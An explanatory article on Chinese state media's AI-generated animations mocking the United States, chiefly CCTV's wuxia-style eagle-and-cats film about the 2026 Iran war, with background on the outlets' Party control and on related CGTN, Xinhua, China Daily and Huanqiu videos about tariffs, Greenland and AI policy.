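# Chinese state media's AI animations mocking the United States

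## What did AP report, and who makes these videos?

In 2026 Chinese state media published a series of short AI-generated animations that mock the United States. State media are news organisations that a government owns or directs, and in China the ruling Communist Party also directs them. Several of the animations are allegories, stories whose characters and events stand for real ones without naming them, and the United States tends to appear in them as an eagle. The American news agency Associated Press (AP) described the practice in a report from Beijing on 10 April 2026. Newspapers in other countries carried the report, including Malaysia's The Star, under the title *China’s state media turns to social media and AI* (2026).

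AP's main example, in the text Newsday carried, was a five-minute film by the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV). It retells the Iran war in the style of classic martial-arts cinema, with a white eagle as the United States and Persian cats as the Iranians. The film came out in late March, according to *How China's propaganda is spinning the Iran war* (Zheng, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW. AP's other two examples, both from the Xinhua news agency, were a February music video about President Donald Trump's threat to take over Greenland and a March short about his plans for the Western Hemisphere.

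All three were made with generative video models, AI systems that produce moving images, and often sound, from a written description, a still picture or another clip. The maker describes a shot, checks the result and usually tries again, without filming a scene or drawing frames. One full-time creator of cat videos said that refining a single segment used to take about ten attempts and now often takes more, according to Xinhua's *Viral AI-generated pets win hearts, revenue for Chinese creators* (2026). The same article describes an illustrator who pieced together a first clip with free credits after ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its Seedance 2.0 model in February, with far fewer resources than a broadcaster that has a budget and a staff of editors.

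The war behind CCTV's film began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, which disrupted oil and gas trade far beyond the region. China did not fight, but it had a lot to lose because it imports half of the crude oil it needs and 45% of its liquefied petroleum gas from the Middle East, according to *How China sees the Iran War*, a study of Chinese commentary from the first weeks of the conflict. China's Foreign Ministry had already condemned the killing of Khamenei as a violation of international law and called for an immediate end to military operations, so CCTV's film took the same side as the government.

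AP concluded more broadly that state media were now using social media and AI to make Beijing's once "dogmatic and rigid" messages entertaining. Shi Anbin, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told AP that AI-made "infotainment" was becoming routine and was likely to work better on younger audiences around the world. Wang Zichen of the Center for China & Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that the message resonated with growing audiences. AP cited no survey or experiment to support these opinions, but the change in style is much easier to establish because anyone can watch the videos.

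A third expert, Andrew Chubb of Lancaster University, told AP that the Iran film was "hardly even like propaganda" and felt closer to historical fiction. That fairly describes the experience of watching it, but the film could still be propaganda, which is communication meant to win support for a political position, whether or not its claims are true. An enjoyable film can serve that purpose as well as a slogan can. The Chinese word, *xuanchuan*, has less negative connotations than the English one, and the Party uses it freely for its own work. Its translators prefer "publicity" or "public communication", which is why the same Party office appears in English as both the Central Propaganda Department and the Central Publicity Department. "External propaganda" is the Party's term for messaging to audiences outside China.

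### The outlets and their owners

CCTV is China's national television broadcaster, with seventeen numbered channels and a mostly Chinese audience. China Global Television Network (CGTN) is its foreign-language arm. Both belong to China Media Group, which the Party created in March 2018 by merging CCTV and CGTN with the national and international radio services. CCTV had previously answered to a department of the State Council, China's cabinet. The new group formally remained under the State Council but came under the leadership of the Propaganda Department. China Media Project (2018), a research group that studies Chinese journalism, translated the merger plan, which gives China Media Group the tasks, among other duties, of spreading the Party's theories, political line and policies and working "to tell China's story well".

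Shen Haixiong has been president and editor-in-chief of the group since its creation, and he is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, which supervises the broadcaster, according to *China Media Group*, a profile in the State Media Monitor database. The Media and Journalism Research Center maintains the database. CCTV earns large sums from advertising, but the database's researchers estimate that public money still covers more than half of the group's spending.

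Ofcom (2021), the United Kingdom's communications regulator, also examined this chain of ownership, and it withdrew CGTN's broadcast licence in February 2021. The company that held the licence had no control over the programmes. CGTN proposed to transfer the licence to another company, whose only shareholder was CCTV. British law does not allow political bodies to control a broadcast licence, and Ofcom concluded, partly from CGTN's own correspondence with it, that the Communist Party ultimately controlled CCTV through China Media Group.

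Xinhua, China's national news agency, dates from 1931, publishes in 15 languages and supplies more than 8,200 news organisations worldwide. It sits directly under the State Council, and its wording of central government announcements is the official one. State Media Monitor's *Xinhua* records that the agency used its 2026 budget to remind staff that they are Party people before they are Xinhua people. The database also moved Xinhua out of its "State-Controlled" category because the same budget showed that direct government funding made up only 29.3% of the agency's resources. Xinhua does not disclose who its paying customers are. The researchers stressed that the new label reflects the accounts and that the Party's control had not loosened.

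China Daily is an English-language newspaper founded in 1981 for foreign readers. The Communist Party's Central Committee owns it and manages it through the Propaganda Department, and its stated mission is to let the world understand China, according to State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026). The newspaper claims 470 million users across all its media, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure.

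None of the four outlets has an independent board or a charter that protects its editors. State Media Monitor's *China* classes none of the 17 active Chinese organisations it covers as independent. In February 2020 the US State Department put Xinhua, CGTN, China Daily and two other outlets under the rules that apply to foreign diplomatic missions. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported the decision but cautioned that not every Chinese outlet answers to the state or always produces propaganda. That caution is sound for Chinese media in general but applies little to these four outlets.

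Party direction can extend to the wording of an article. Hannah Waight, Yin Yuan, Margaret Roberts and Brandon Stewart measured how much newspaper text the authorities had scripted in advance. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of their 2025 study, scripted material rose from 7% to 20% of front-page content between 2012 and 2021, and papers increasingly reprinted it word for word. Because the study covered news text, it cannot show whether anyone in the Propaganda Department wrote or approved a particular cartoon. The government has used this uncertainty to distance itself from a video. When an AI animation by China Daily drew a diplomatic protest from the Philippines in July 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that it was not an act of the government.

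### Two separate audiences

China's authorities block most of the large Western platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube. People in mainland China use domestic services instead, such as the short-video app Douyin, the microblog Weibo, the messaging app WeChat and the video site Bilibili. Creators who want to reach audiences both in China and abroad therefore have to post on both sets of platforms. The cat-video creator whom Xinhua interviewed does this, and has about 231,000 of their roughly 1.8 million followers on Instagram.

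A political video can spread separately in China and abroad, sometimes through different people. CCTV released the Iran film on social media, and it spread widely among Chinese viewers, who praised it for making a complicated war easy to follow. It reached English speakers only after an X user added subtitles and posted the clip, which drew more than a million views in a few days. AP did not name that user or report any tie to the Chinese state. The best-known example of China's new foreign messaging therefore seems to have become popular in China before someone else brought it to a foreign audience. China Daily, by contrast, posted its July animation on Facebook, where few people in mainland China could have seen it.

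Chinese audiences were getting the same message about the war from many sources. *How China sees the Iran War* draws on 741 hashtags about the conflict collected from Chinese social media, and treats those hosted by Party and state outlets as a guide to how the outlets wanted the public to see events. It finds that editorials, posts and commentary portrayed the United States as a destabilising power and China as a restrained and responsible one. Viewers in China saw CCTV's film alongside this coverage, but an American who came across the subtitled clip on X had probably seen none of it.

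Beijing has also invested in Xinhua and CCTV so that they can publish directly to foreigners in many languages, and local media groups have set up "international communication centers" with their own websites and social media accounts, as Fortune (2024) reported. AP described a "matrix" of accounts on X, Facebook and other platforms, run by diplomats, state outlets, influencers and even bots.

### From slogans to internet humour

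The policy behind this effort predates generative video. On 19 August 2013, within a year of becoming Party leader, Xi Jinping addressed a national conference on propaganda and ideology. Two days later, the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed an account of the speech on its front page, *胸怀大局把握大势着眼大事 努力把宣传思想工作做得更好* (Ni, 2013). Xi told officials to take great care over external propaganda, find new methods for it, and create concepts and expressions that would make sense both in China and abroad. This instruction ended with the phrase that became the slogan, which China Media Project's *Telling China’s Story Well* translates as "telling China's story well, communicating China's voice well".

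The official English text, *Strengthen Public Communication* (Xi, 2025), replaces "external propaganda" with "international communication" and gives the aim as "telling accurate and engaging stories of China". The sentence that the *People's Daily* printed has no counterpart to "accurate". Both versions only summarize the speech, and the original may have been harsher. Sources told the *South China Morning Post* that it was "far stronger" than the published summary, according to MacroPolo (2018), a think tank's publication on Chinese politics. Xi gave the media the same task at another national conference in August 2018, according to *Xi: Spreading China's story key mission* (An, 2018).

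A 2020 *People's Daily* article by Xu Shana, an official in Fujian province, helps explain how a slogan about China's own story connects to cartoons about America. China Media Project regards the article as one of the best definitions of the phrase. Xu mostly asked for praise of the Party's competence, traditional culture and China's peaceful intentions, but also wanted a "counter-agenda" that would explain from history how certain Western powers are "self-interested, hypocritical and cold-blooded". A cartoon eagle that bullies smaller animals fits that counter-agenda well.

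The change of tone began with domestic propaganda, because young people had stopped listening. Party newspapers used to fill their pages with speeches and slogans, and students and junior officials complained about the dry material they had to learn for exams on Party history. According to AP, propaganda officials then borrowed from popular culture, using internet slang to retell the Party's history and rap to praise its achievements. They cast pop singers and well-known actors in patriotic films so that audiences would come for the stars, not because an employer had handed out free tickets. Even television dramas about corruption investigations became hits, with sharp dialogue and good acting. In his 2013 speech, Xi had already called for material that people would love to hear, read and watch.

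By January 2026 this approach had spread to foreign affairs. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Chinese state-linked accounts responded with AI-generated memes in the irreverent style of Trump's own posts. *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on online influence, documented these responses, including a CCTV post on Douyin. The Greenland song followed in February and the Iran film in March. For the film, CCTV drew on wuxia, an older Chinese genre of martial-arts fiction and film about wandering fighters. Alicja Bachulska, who studies China for the European Council on Foreign Relations, argued in Zheng's article that AI made the official line "much more palatable" and more fun for a Chinese audience than dry television coverage.

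State media have continued to make AI animations since AP's report. On 18 October 2026 China Media Group launched an AI platform for making short dramas and animated series in several languages (CGTN, *CMG launches multilingual AI production platform at Shanghai audio-visual arts event*, 2026). Six days later Xinhua published an English-language "AI Cartoon", *Denuclearization for thee, deterrence for me* (2026), about an American nuclear exercise that had started that week. Its caption was two lines of mock dialogue with emoji.

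## What does the martial-arts film about the Iran war say?

CCTV's film retells the opening weeks of the Iran war as a feud between an eagle and a clan of cats, and closes with a maxim about stopping violence. CCTV released it on 18 March 2026, less than three weeks after the war began, in its series AI奇谈 ("AI Strange Tales"). *How AI-Generated Allegory Functions In Digital Propaganda* (Andreas, Putra and Maulana, 2026), a scene-by-scene study from Indonesia, provides these details. Zheng's article suggests a slightly later date because it describes the week the film went viral.

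### One film, several titles

The full Chinese title is 止戈为武：流金谷无"鹰"家. The second half names the setting, 流金谷 (Liujin Valley, the "valley of flowing gold"), and puns on 无赢家 (*wu yingjia*), "no winners". CCTV replaced 赢, "win", with 鹰, "eagle", which has the same sound in a different tone. The phrase therefore means both that nobody wins in the valley and that it is no home for an eagle.

The first half, 止戈为武 (*zhi ge wei wu*), plays on the character 武, "martial", which contains 止, "stop", and 戈, an ancient bladed weapon on a pole. The phrase means that a true warrior stops the weapons. China-US Focus' *CCTV Makes an Anti-War AI Animation* (2026) traces the idea to the *Zuo Zhuan*, a chronicle about 2,400 years old, in which King Zhuang of Chu refuses to put up a monument to a victory. The king reads the character as a moral lesson, but many scholars of early Chinese writing think that 止 was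 originally a picture of a foot, so that 武 showed a soldier marching to war.

The pun does not survive translation, and English speakers have used at least six names for the film:

- *Art of Peace: Gold Flow Valley*, in China-US Focus
- *The Feuds of Liujin Valley*, in Zheng's article, from the film's Chinese nickname 流金谷恩仇录
- *White Eagle Alliance vs. The Persian Cats*, in the Indonesian study
- *The White Eagle and Persian Cat*, in *From La Fontaine to LEGO*, an essay on cartoon characters in propaganda
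- *White Eagle vs Persian Cat*, in Blog for Arizona's *The Whole World is Laughing At US*, a post on a partisan American blog
- *The Eagle vs. The Persian Cat*, in *Chinese State Media Deploys AI Animation*, a forum post from the week of the release

Only the first of these keeps the reference to peace. Most of the others sound like a match between two animals, so English speakers may expect a different subject than Chinese viewers do.

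### The story

The film takes place in a dry canyon in the jianghu, the imaginary world of wuxia stories. Chen's *White eagles and Persian cats*, a *South China Morning Post* report, describes the valley as a chokepoint that holds "black iron essence", which people need for weapons and everyday life. The opening shot shows a piece of it, a black stone glowing red in the ground. The White Eagle, who wears a crown and a robe, dominates the valley and forces everyone to trade the iron in "white eagle gold tickets". The film also hints at an "evil fire", which China-US Focus takes to mean nuclear energy.

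The eagle attacks the Persian cats and kills their leader. The survivors, in black cloaks, swear revenge. They have little to fight with, so they send wooden birds against the eagle, who shoots them down with golden needles. The needles cost far more than the birds, and a vulture who advises the eagle warns that spending at this rate will bankrupt him. The cats then trick the eagle into thinking an attack is coming. He fires an even more advanced and expensive weapon, and discovers that he has destroyed an army of scarecrows.

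In the next scene, Persian kittens are sitting at their school desks when the eagle attacks, and the explosion tears them apart. Someone cradles a single survivor. From this point the cats are willing to accept any sacrifice. In the order Andreas and colleagues give, it is only after the attack that missiles fly through the canyon to the words "For revenge" and a red-eyed cat threatens to cut the eagle off at "Heaven's Gorge". The closing of the trade route, which stands for Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, therefore looks like a response to the killing of children.

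The eagle expects the traders to come begging to join his side. "Are the camels already kneeling outside the door?" he asks. Instead, a chamber of commerce made up of camels, bears and gazelles has formed a caravan and taken the north side of the mountain, well away from the fighting. On the road the animals complain that it is getting harder to do business with gold tickets. They trample the tickets and decide to barter or find other ways to pay. The eagle and the cats fight on to exhaustion. Finally, a brush paints the character 武 and separates it into "stop" and "weapon", and the film ends with the maxim that the highest martial art is to stop violence.

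### How closely the story follows the war

Much of the first half is clearly modeled on real events. The cats' leader stands for Khamenei, and the strikes that killed him also killed several other senior officials, as Chen reported. The needles and birds refer to a real problem for the United States and Israel, which were using expensive weapons to stop cheap Iranian drones. A Patriot interceptor missile costs roughly $4 million, while common estimates for one of Iran's Shahed drones are in the tens of thousands of dollars. Iran can lose nearly every drone in an attack and still spend less than the defender. Neither this comparison nor the film accounts for the value of whatever the interceptor protects, which may be far higher than $4 million.

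The school scene refers to the bombing of a school in the Iranian city of Minab. *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* (Alpert, 2026) attributes the bombing to American forces. Death tolls vary: 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* quotes a post mourning 168 schoolchildren, while Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) gives a figure of about 120. Newsweek also describes press reports, citing American officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. CCTV had good grounds for showing that an American attack killed children in a classroom, but in China-US Focus' retelling, the eagle attacks the school with no suggestion of a mistake.

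The ending is much further from real events. Zheng reads the merchants' detour as a veiled advertisement for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building railways, ports and other trade links abroad, but the world did not find an easy way around the closed strait. In June the United States and Iran reportedly agreed to stop fighting and reopen the strait, but Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, noted that there had been no substantial progress. On 29 November, CGTN's *Iran vows new military operations to drive US out of West Asia* (2026) still described rising tension over an American naval blockade and security in the strait.

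The gold tickets stand for the US dollar, in which sellers price most internationally traded oil. Chen lists new alliances that want to rely less on the dollar among the real developments behind the plot. But relying less on the dollar is a much smaller step than abandoning it, and nothing in the first three weeks of the war could have shown that traders were about to abandon it, so CCTV was making a forecast. Its forecast that the war would hurt the eagle has proved more accurate. In November Trump acknowledged that the war had played a role in the midterm elections, in which the Republicans lost control of Congress, but insisted it had been worth it, according to CGTN's *Trump says Iran war will continue as Tehran shows no retreat* (2026).

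| In the film | What it stands for | What reporting establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The killing of the cats' leader | The death of Ali Khamenei | American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February (Chen) |
| The valley and its black iron essence | The Strait of Hormuz and Gulf oil | Iran closed the strait, and the dispute over it continued in late November (CGTN) |
| The "evil fire" | Nuclear energy | The film only hints at this, so there is no specific claim to check |
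| Wooden birds and golden needles | Iranian drones and the weapons that intercept them | The difference in cost is real (Zheng) |
| The scarecrows | Expensive strikes on worthless targets | China-US Focus names no matching event |
| The kittens' school | The school in Minab | American forces bombed it (Alpert), but counts of the dead differ |
| The merchants' detour | Trade that avoids the war, or the Belt and Road Initiative | The disruption was real, but the easy way around it was not |
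| The trampled gold tickets | A world that stops using the dollar | Some alliances want to rely less on the dollar (Chen), but the mass rejection is a forecast |

### What the story leaves out

The film's biggest omission is Israel, America's partner in the first strikes, which no animal clearly represents. China-US Focus suggests that viewers can see the vulture and a fox, which both circle the eagle, as opportunistic allies. But someone who learned about the war only from the film would not know that a second country had helped start it.

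China-US Focus connects this to the Chinese name for the conflict, 美伊战争, "the US-Iran War". English speakers tend to name wars after where they were fought, as with the Korean, Vietnam and Iraq wars, which leaves out the United States even though it was a main combatant. The Chinese name includes the United States but omits Israel.

Other Chinese outlets did mention Israel's role. Global Times wrote of "US-Israeli strikes", and *How China sees the Iran War* found that one of the main themes in Chinese discussion of the war was condemnation of both countries for unlawful "hegemonism", meaning domination of weaker states. A general ban on criticising Israel therefore cannot explain why the film leaves it out. CCTV may have wanted one villain for a five-minute story, or it may have cared more about criticising the United States.

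The Gulf states are in the background. The camels represent the Arab world and are merchants whose main problem is how to keep trading. Near the end, one looks into the camera and says, "It's buying and selling." The real Gulf states have much more at stake, because the war is taking place around them and their exports depend on the strait.

No character represents China, although the whole film looks Chinese. China-US Focus wrote that the canyon looks more like the Three Gorges on the Yangtze than the Strait of Hormuz, and the camels' patient advice sounds like Chinese foreign policy. Leaving China out of the cast lets CCTV comment on the war without portraying Beijing as a party to it. It also hides China's interest in the outcome. China depends on Middle Eastern oil, so it has strong reasons to want the strait open, whatever it thinks about the morality of the war.

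The film does not criticise Iran's government. The cats' leader first appears as the victim of an assassination, and none of the published retellings mentions a cat who opposed him or suffered under his rule. Real Iranians have repeatedly protested in large numbers against the system that Khamenei led. Iran's nuclear programme, the subject of a long dispute with Washington before the war, appears only in the hint about an evil fire. This leaves the eagle with hardly any motive except greed and arrogance.

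### A study of fifteen scenes

Andreas and colleagues used the French critic Roland Barthes's three layers of meaning to analyze how the pictures, sound and dialogue support this story. Denotation is what a picture literally shows. Connotation is what it suggests to people who share a culture. Myth is a broader belief about the world that the picture makes seem natural. The film's opening shot, for example, denotes a glowing stone in dry ground. The researchers took its connotation to be danger and a struggle over oil, and its myth to be that wars are fought over valuable things that somebody has to seize or defend.

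The researchers used a version of the film published on YouTube on 21 March. They watched it repeatedly, divided it into scenes by hand and selected 15. For each scene, they recorded the type of shot, camera angle, music and dialogue, then interpreted the three layers. They also drew on the work of the British cultural theorist Stuart Hall to consider who has the power to produce and spread such images, in this case a state broadcaster.

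The researchers concluded that the film turns a complicated conflict into a moral contest between aggression and resistance. The animals make the political message softer and easier to follow. Low camera angles tend to make characters look powerful and high ones make them look exposed, while the martial music makes the fighting feel epic. The researchers also noticed that the scenes move from a fight over resources, through secret orders and air attacks, to trade, which makes the move away from the dollar look like the natural result of the war.

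Their notes on individual scenes describe a hooded cat with red eyes and an open mouth as an image of threat and collective anger, and another red-eyed cat appears later. These cats are supposed to represent dignified resistance, so the film may be less flattering to Iran, at least visually, than the overall finding suggests.

In another scene, the crowned eagle scoffs at an enemy who wants to attack by night. The researchers read him as an honourable leader who rejects dirty tricks. But his remark fits the scarecrow episode, in which he is about to waste his best weapon on dummies. If it belongs there, the scene mocks him, and the researchers missed this because they interpreted the shot without enough of the surrounding plot.

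The English translation of the Mandarin dialogue, which the researchers produced with a GPT model, causes similar problems. Their table puts the line "Keep shooting until he has no wood left" next to a picture of cats with a box of wooden birds. In the story the wood belongs to the cats, so they have no reason to say this about the eagle. Either the translation is wrong or someone on the other side says the line.

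The researchers give no rule for choosing the 15 scenes, so another team could have picked different ones and found a different balance. They do not report whether two people working separately reached the same interpretations. They acknowledge that they studied a single video and cannot tell how real viewers understood it. Their claims that the film is persuasive and that its myth works "beneath conscious awareness" are therefore hypotheses. Their claims about the role of AI are also hypotheses, because they did not compare the film with a similar hand-drawn cartoon. The study is useful as a record of what is on screen and as one informed interpretation of it.

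### Anti-war or anti-American?

China-US Focus called the film "anti-war" in its headline, and there is good evidence for that. The Chinese title praises the fighter who stops the fighting. Neither the eagle nor the cats win, and the merchants do best because they stay out of it. King Zhuang did not want a monument even though he had won his battle, so CCTV chose a story about restraint by the stronger side. The school scene shows what weapons do to children, who are portrayed as kittens. Global Times later worried that virtual effects in American and Iranian AI videos "dilute the brutality of artillery fire". CCTV's cartoon is open to the same criticism, although it does not treat the deaths as a joke.

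The film, however, puts almost all the blame on the eagle. He exploits the valley, starts the war and kills the children, while the cats only use violence in response to something he did. A film against war in general would probably include a victim on the eagle's side, but the retellings by AP, Zheng and China-US Focus do not mention one. China-US Focus expected Western audiences to find the film too neatly divided into good and evil.

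Some viewers abroad saw only the attack on the United States. Blog for Arizona enjoyed the film as a "roast of American power" and described the eagle as reckless and easy to outplay, without mentioning the maxim about stopping violence. *From La Fontaine to LEGO* equates the eagle with "US imperialism". The forum post focused more on the film's craft but also noted that viewers know exactly whom they are supposed to support. These three reactions come from people who chose to write about the film, so they cannot show how most viewers took it. They do suggest that the anti-American message is easy to understand without knowing Chinese characters or classical chronicles, whereas the peace message depends on both the title and the last scene.

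Two scholars Zheng interviewed see the film as part of a larger effort by Beijing. W.A. Figueroa, a historian at the University of Groningen, said Chinese officials had described the war from the beginning as illegal and a threat to global stability. In his view, presenting China as steady and diplomatic by contrast counters Washington's accusation that China is the destabilising power, and also conveys to people in China that their country is doing well. Alicja Bachulska emphasised rivalry, saying that China's political elites look at every world event for ways to strengthen the story that the United States is a discredited "neo-imperial power".

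Figueroa's account fits the news coverage around the film better than it fits the film itself, in which China never appears and only the camels are calm and steady. Bachulska's account explains the large role of the gold tickets, which the anti-war reading cannot. A story about the futility of war would work without a currency. The eagle could attack, the cats could retaliate, both could exhaust themselves, and the brush could still paint its character. But CCTV put the tickets at the start of the conflict and had the merchants trample them just before the end. The tickets represent American economic power, which existed long before the war and would remain after a ceasefire.

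The film is therefore against the war and uses it as an argument against American dominance. CCTV could easily combine the two messages because both matched the Chinese government's position on the war.

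## Which other AI videos have mocked the United States?

CGTN started an AI-animated series about the United States two years before CCTV's Iran film. CGTN, Xinhua and China Daily then made songs, a short science-fiction film and a series of very brief cartoons, most of them in English.

### "A Fractured America"

CGTN's series began on 17 March 2024, less than eight months before a US presidential election. CGTN (2024) presented it as a response to "the frequent chaos of America's democratic disturbances". First Voice, a CGTN commentary unit, made the episodes, which last just over a minute each. A robotic female voice narrates them in English. CGTN posted the series mainly on YouTube and Western social networks and added Mandarin subtitles only to the copies on WeChat, according to VOA's *China's Cognitive Warfare Campaign Targets Americans with AI Generated Cartoons*. The language, platforms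 and subject matter suggest that the series was aimed at Americans.

The first episode is about strikes, which CGTN attributed to "structural imbalances" in American politics and the economy. The second opens with an anti-war protest in a rural Virginia town and accuses the military of controlling the rest of the government, the media and the universities so that it can make money from foreign wars. Near the end, the Earth explodes, and the narrator says over a view of the Statue of Liberty that the real threat is "right here, in the U.S." The third episode presents the American dream as an illusion, in which freedom means freedom to become addicted, homeless or unjustly imprisoned. CGTN then released new episodes daily, without the AI notice that the first had carried.

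VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, called the series "cognitive warfare" and accused China of implanting the idea of mass riots. The episodes it described show strikers and protesters but contain no call to riot, and VOA cited no evidence from inside CGTN about the network's aims. It also called the strikes in the first episode a fictional crisis, although American car workers, screenwriters and actors held long strikes in 2023. The second episode is easier to fault because it invents the Virginia protest and portrays the military as controlling every branch of government, when the military has to argue with Congress over its budget each year.

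Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that traditional animators could have made everything in the series. She thought AI mattered because it let CGTN produce more, and in fluent English, without paying people who knew American society well.

In *Guerrilla influencers and AI news anchors*, a column for the London newspaper City AM, Ruby Osman found the series uneven, sometimes bizarre and poorly voiced, yet "head and shoulders above the usual state media output". She also described an AI-generated song about American debt that Xinhua posted on X about a month after the series began. Its video shows increasingly grotesque Uncle Sams, and the singer's answer to the debt is that "with dollars in hand we can dance around". Osman thought the song worked because many Americans already worried about the debt.

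Osman's main criticism was that such videos cannot win foreigners over to China. She argued that this is harder than attacking the United States, because Chinese outlets prefer good news about their own country and audiences abroad expect the media to criticise governments. Journalists also have a strong incentive to write for "an audience of one", producing what they think the top leadership wants to see. Osman cited Zhao Qizheng, a former head of the State Council's information office, who in 2020 recommended telling foreigners about China's "70 per cent brightness and 30 per cent backwardness". Few of the later videos about the United States mention life in China, so they offer little evidence of whether this advice works.

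### A song and a robot against tariffs

Time (2025) reported that CGTN and Xinhua had each released an AI video by 3 April 2025, the day after Trump announced steep new tariffs on imports from most of the world. Trump called the day of the announcement "Liberation Day". The new tariff on Chinese goods was 34%, on top of the 20% he had already added that year.

CGTN's video was a song of 2 minutes and 42 seconds, "Look What You Taxed Us Through", with the lyrics on screen in English and Chinese. CGTN modelled it on a Taylor Swift hit and seems to have mixed real footage with AI-generated scenes, according to the technology site BGR. The singer, an American consumer, complains to Trump that "groceries cost a kidney, gas a lung". In one scene, a woman at her kitchen table stares at an empty fork, according to *Robots, fraught consumers star in China AI videos mocking tariffs* (2025), a Reuters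 report published by The Star. The video closes with criticism of the tariffs from the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, and *The Economist*.

The song's main claim was reasonable. Time also noted experts' warnings that American consumers would bear much of the cost. But the lyric "tariffs killed our cheap Chinese cars" was wrong. Americans already had hardly any Chinese-brand cars, partly because President Joe Biden had put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars the year before.

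Xinhua's film, "T.A.R.I.F.F.", runs for 3 minutes and 18 seconds and is named after a robot, the Technical Artificial Robot for International Fiscal Functions. An American official called Dr. Mallory switches the robot on and tells it to protect the American people by taxing imports. It tries moderate tariffs first, and industrial production rises, but Dr. Mallory wants more. The robot imposes aggressive tariffs, sees unemployment and living costs climb, and objects that it is harming the people it was built to protect. She insists that tariffs are "a tool of power". The robot finally destroys itself, killing her too.

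In its film, Xinhua makes a more careful argument than the title suggests, allowing that moderate tariffs might help industry. The robot also warns of trade wars and retaliation. China announced its own 34% tariff on American goods on 4 April, the day Xinhua shared the film on X. The film treats retaliation as another consequence of Dr. Mallory's orders and doesn't mention Beijing's decision to retaliate.

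China's Foreign Ministry also released a video on 3 April, which set real images and apparently AI-generated ones to "Imagine" and "We Are the World". The ministry asked viewers whether they wanted a world of greed and tariffs or one of "shared prosperity" and "global solidarity". The ministry is part of the government and not a media outlet, but its video is a useful contrast because it offered something to admire as well as something to dislike. The world it offered was a utopia, and Time remarked that life in China does not look like that either.

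### Greenland and the Americas

In January 2026 the subject changed from the harm Washington does to Americans to the harm it does to other countries. The memes about Maduro's capture came first. Then, on 23 January, the White House posted an AI-generated picture of Trump walking with a penguin towards a Greenlandic flag, captioned "Embrace the penguin". The penguin was already a popular joke, taken from a scene in Werner Herzog's 2007 documentary *Encounters at the End of the World* in which a penguin wanders away from its colony in Antarctica.

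Xinhua replied that penguins do not live in Greenland and added, "Even if there are penguins in Greenland, it would be like this." In the AI video that followed, Trump wears an Uncle Sam costume and drags a struggling penguin on a leash, with a baseball bat in his other hand. LatestLY's *Donald Trump 'Embrace the Penguin' Meme* treated the reply as mockery of American ignorance, but the White House may have known where penguins live, since it was borrowing a meme. The video made a stronger point than the geography correction by keeping the two characters from the White House picture and turning their friendly walk into a kidnapping.

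China Daily published its own response on the day of the White House post. In "I Don't Care", an animated Uncle Sam grins and cackles to a song with the line "I don't care what you say!" The video starts with Greenland but also covers global tariffs and, five weeks before the war, American threats against Iran. China Media Project (2026) cited it as an example of how AI lets the newspaper respond to foreign events almost at once. China Daily could also have prepared a video about several grievances in advance more easily than a joke about a penguin, but nothing published shows whether it did.

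While the two outlets ridiculed Trump over Greenland, the Foreign Ministry distanced itself from the dispute. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had no intention of exploiting divisions between the United States and Europe. The videos gave European viewers a reason to resent Washington without a Chinese diplomat having to offer one.

In February, Xinhua released another video about Greenland, the music video that AP described. A bald eagle in military uniform sings, "Anything I want, I'll get it. One way or another, I'll get it." The second sentence is close to what Trump told Congress in March 2025, when he said of Greenland that "one way or the other, we're going to get it". The song therefore exaggerates less than most of these videos do, but it shows the United States taking whatever it wants and leaves out the negotiations. The month before, Trump had announced that he and NATO's secretary-general,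 Mark Rutte, had discussed a "framework" for a deal on Greenland, which he said would give the United States wide military access and faster rights to mine rare minerals.

The March video followed Trump's "Shield of the Americas" summit. The eagle now wears a suit and locks small birds in a cage for their own safety. "Sometimes, security comes with a little control," he tells them, according to The Star's copy of the AP report. The scene neatly mocks protection that serves the protector. It also portrays the governments at the summit as prisoners, though some may have wanted American help for their own reasons. CCTV's Iran film, which features a third eagle, came out later that month.

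### Captions and ten-second clips

Most of the later examples are much smaller. Xinhua Global Service, which makes material for foreign audiences, publishes them in English under the label "AI Cartoon", usually with a caption of a few lines. In "Uncle Sam's family dinner" (*AI Cartoon*, 7 June 2026), Xinhua said the Iran war had cost American households $100 billion in three months, citing Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm. That is roughly $750 per household. The caption ended, "Guess where America's real priorities lie."

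Xinhua had an AI video on Facebook for the 250th anniversary of American independence on 4 July. 无心简影 (2026) praised it in *新华社在脸书上发的这个视频，AI就该这么用 海外新鲜事*, a post on the Chinese portal Sina, as the way AI should be used. The post ended with a notice that AI had generated the text. It did not describe any of the video's scenes, so it does not show whether Xinhua mocked the anniversary or simply marked it.

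In August, 环球网 (Huanqiu), the Chinese-language website of Global Times, mocked American AI policy in a series whose name means roughly "The world in ten-second cartoons". On 5 August, 网易's *10秒漫话世界｜乱舞AI霸权大棒，伤的只会是美国自己* (2026) reported a clip whose title warned that swinging the "big stick" of AI hegemony would hurt only America. A week later, 环球网's *10秒漫话世界｜编造"蒸馏"说辞，美国上演AI受害者闹剧* (2026) accused Washington of playing the victim over distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. American officials had accused Chinese companies of using distillation to steal from leading American models. Huanqiu called it a common technique and the accusation a pretext for sanctions.

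Huanqiu was right that the technique is common, and Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so they had a real complaint whether or not the threatened sanctions were fair.

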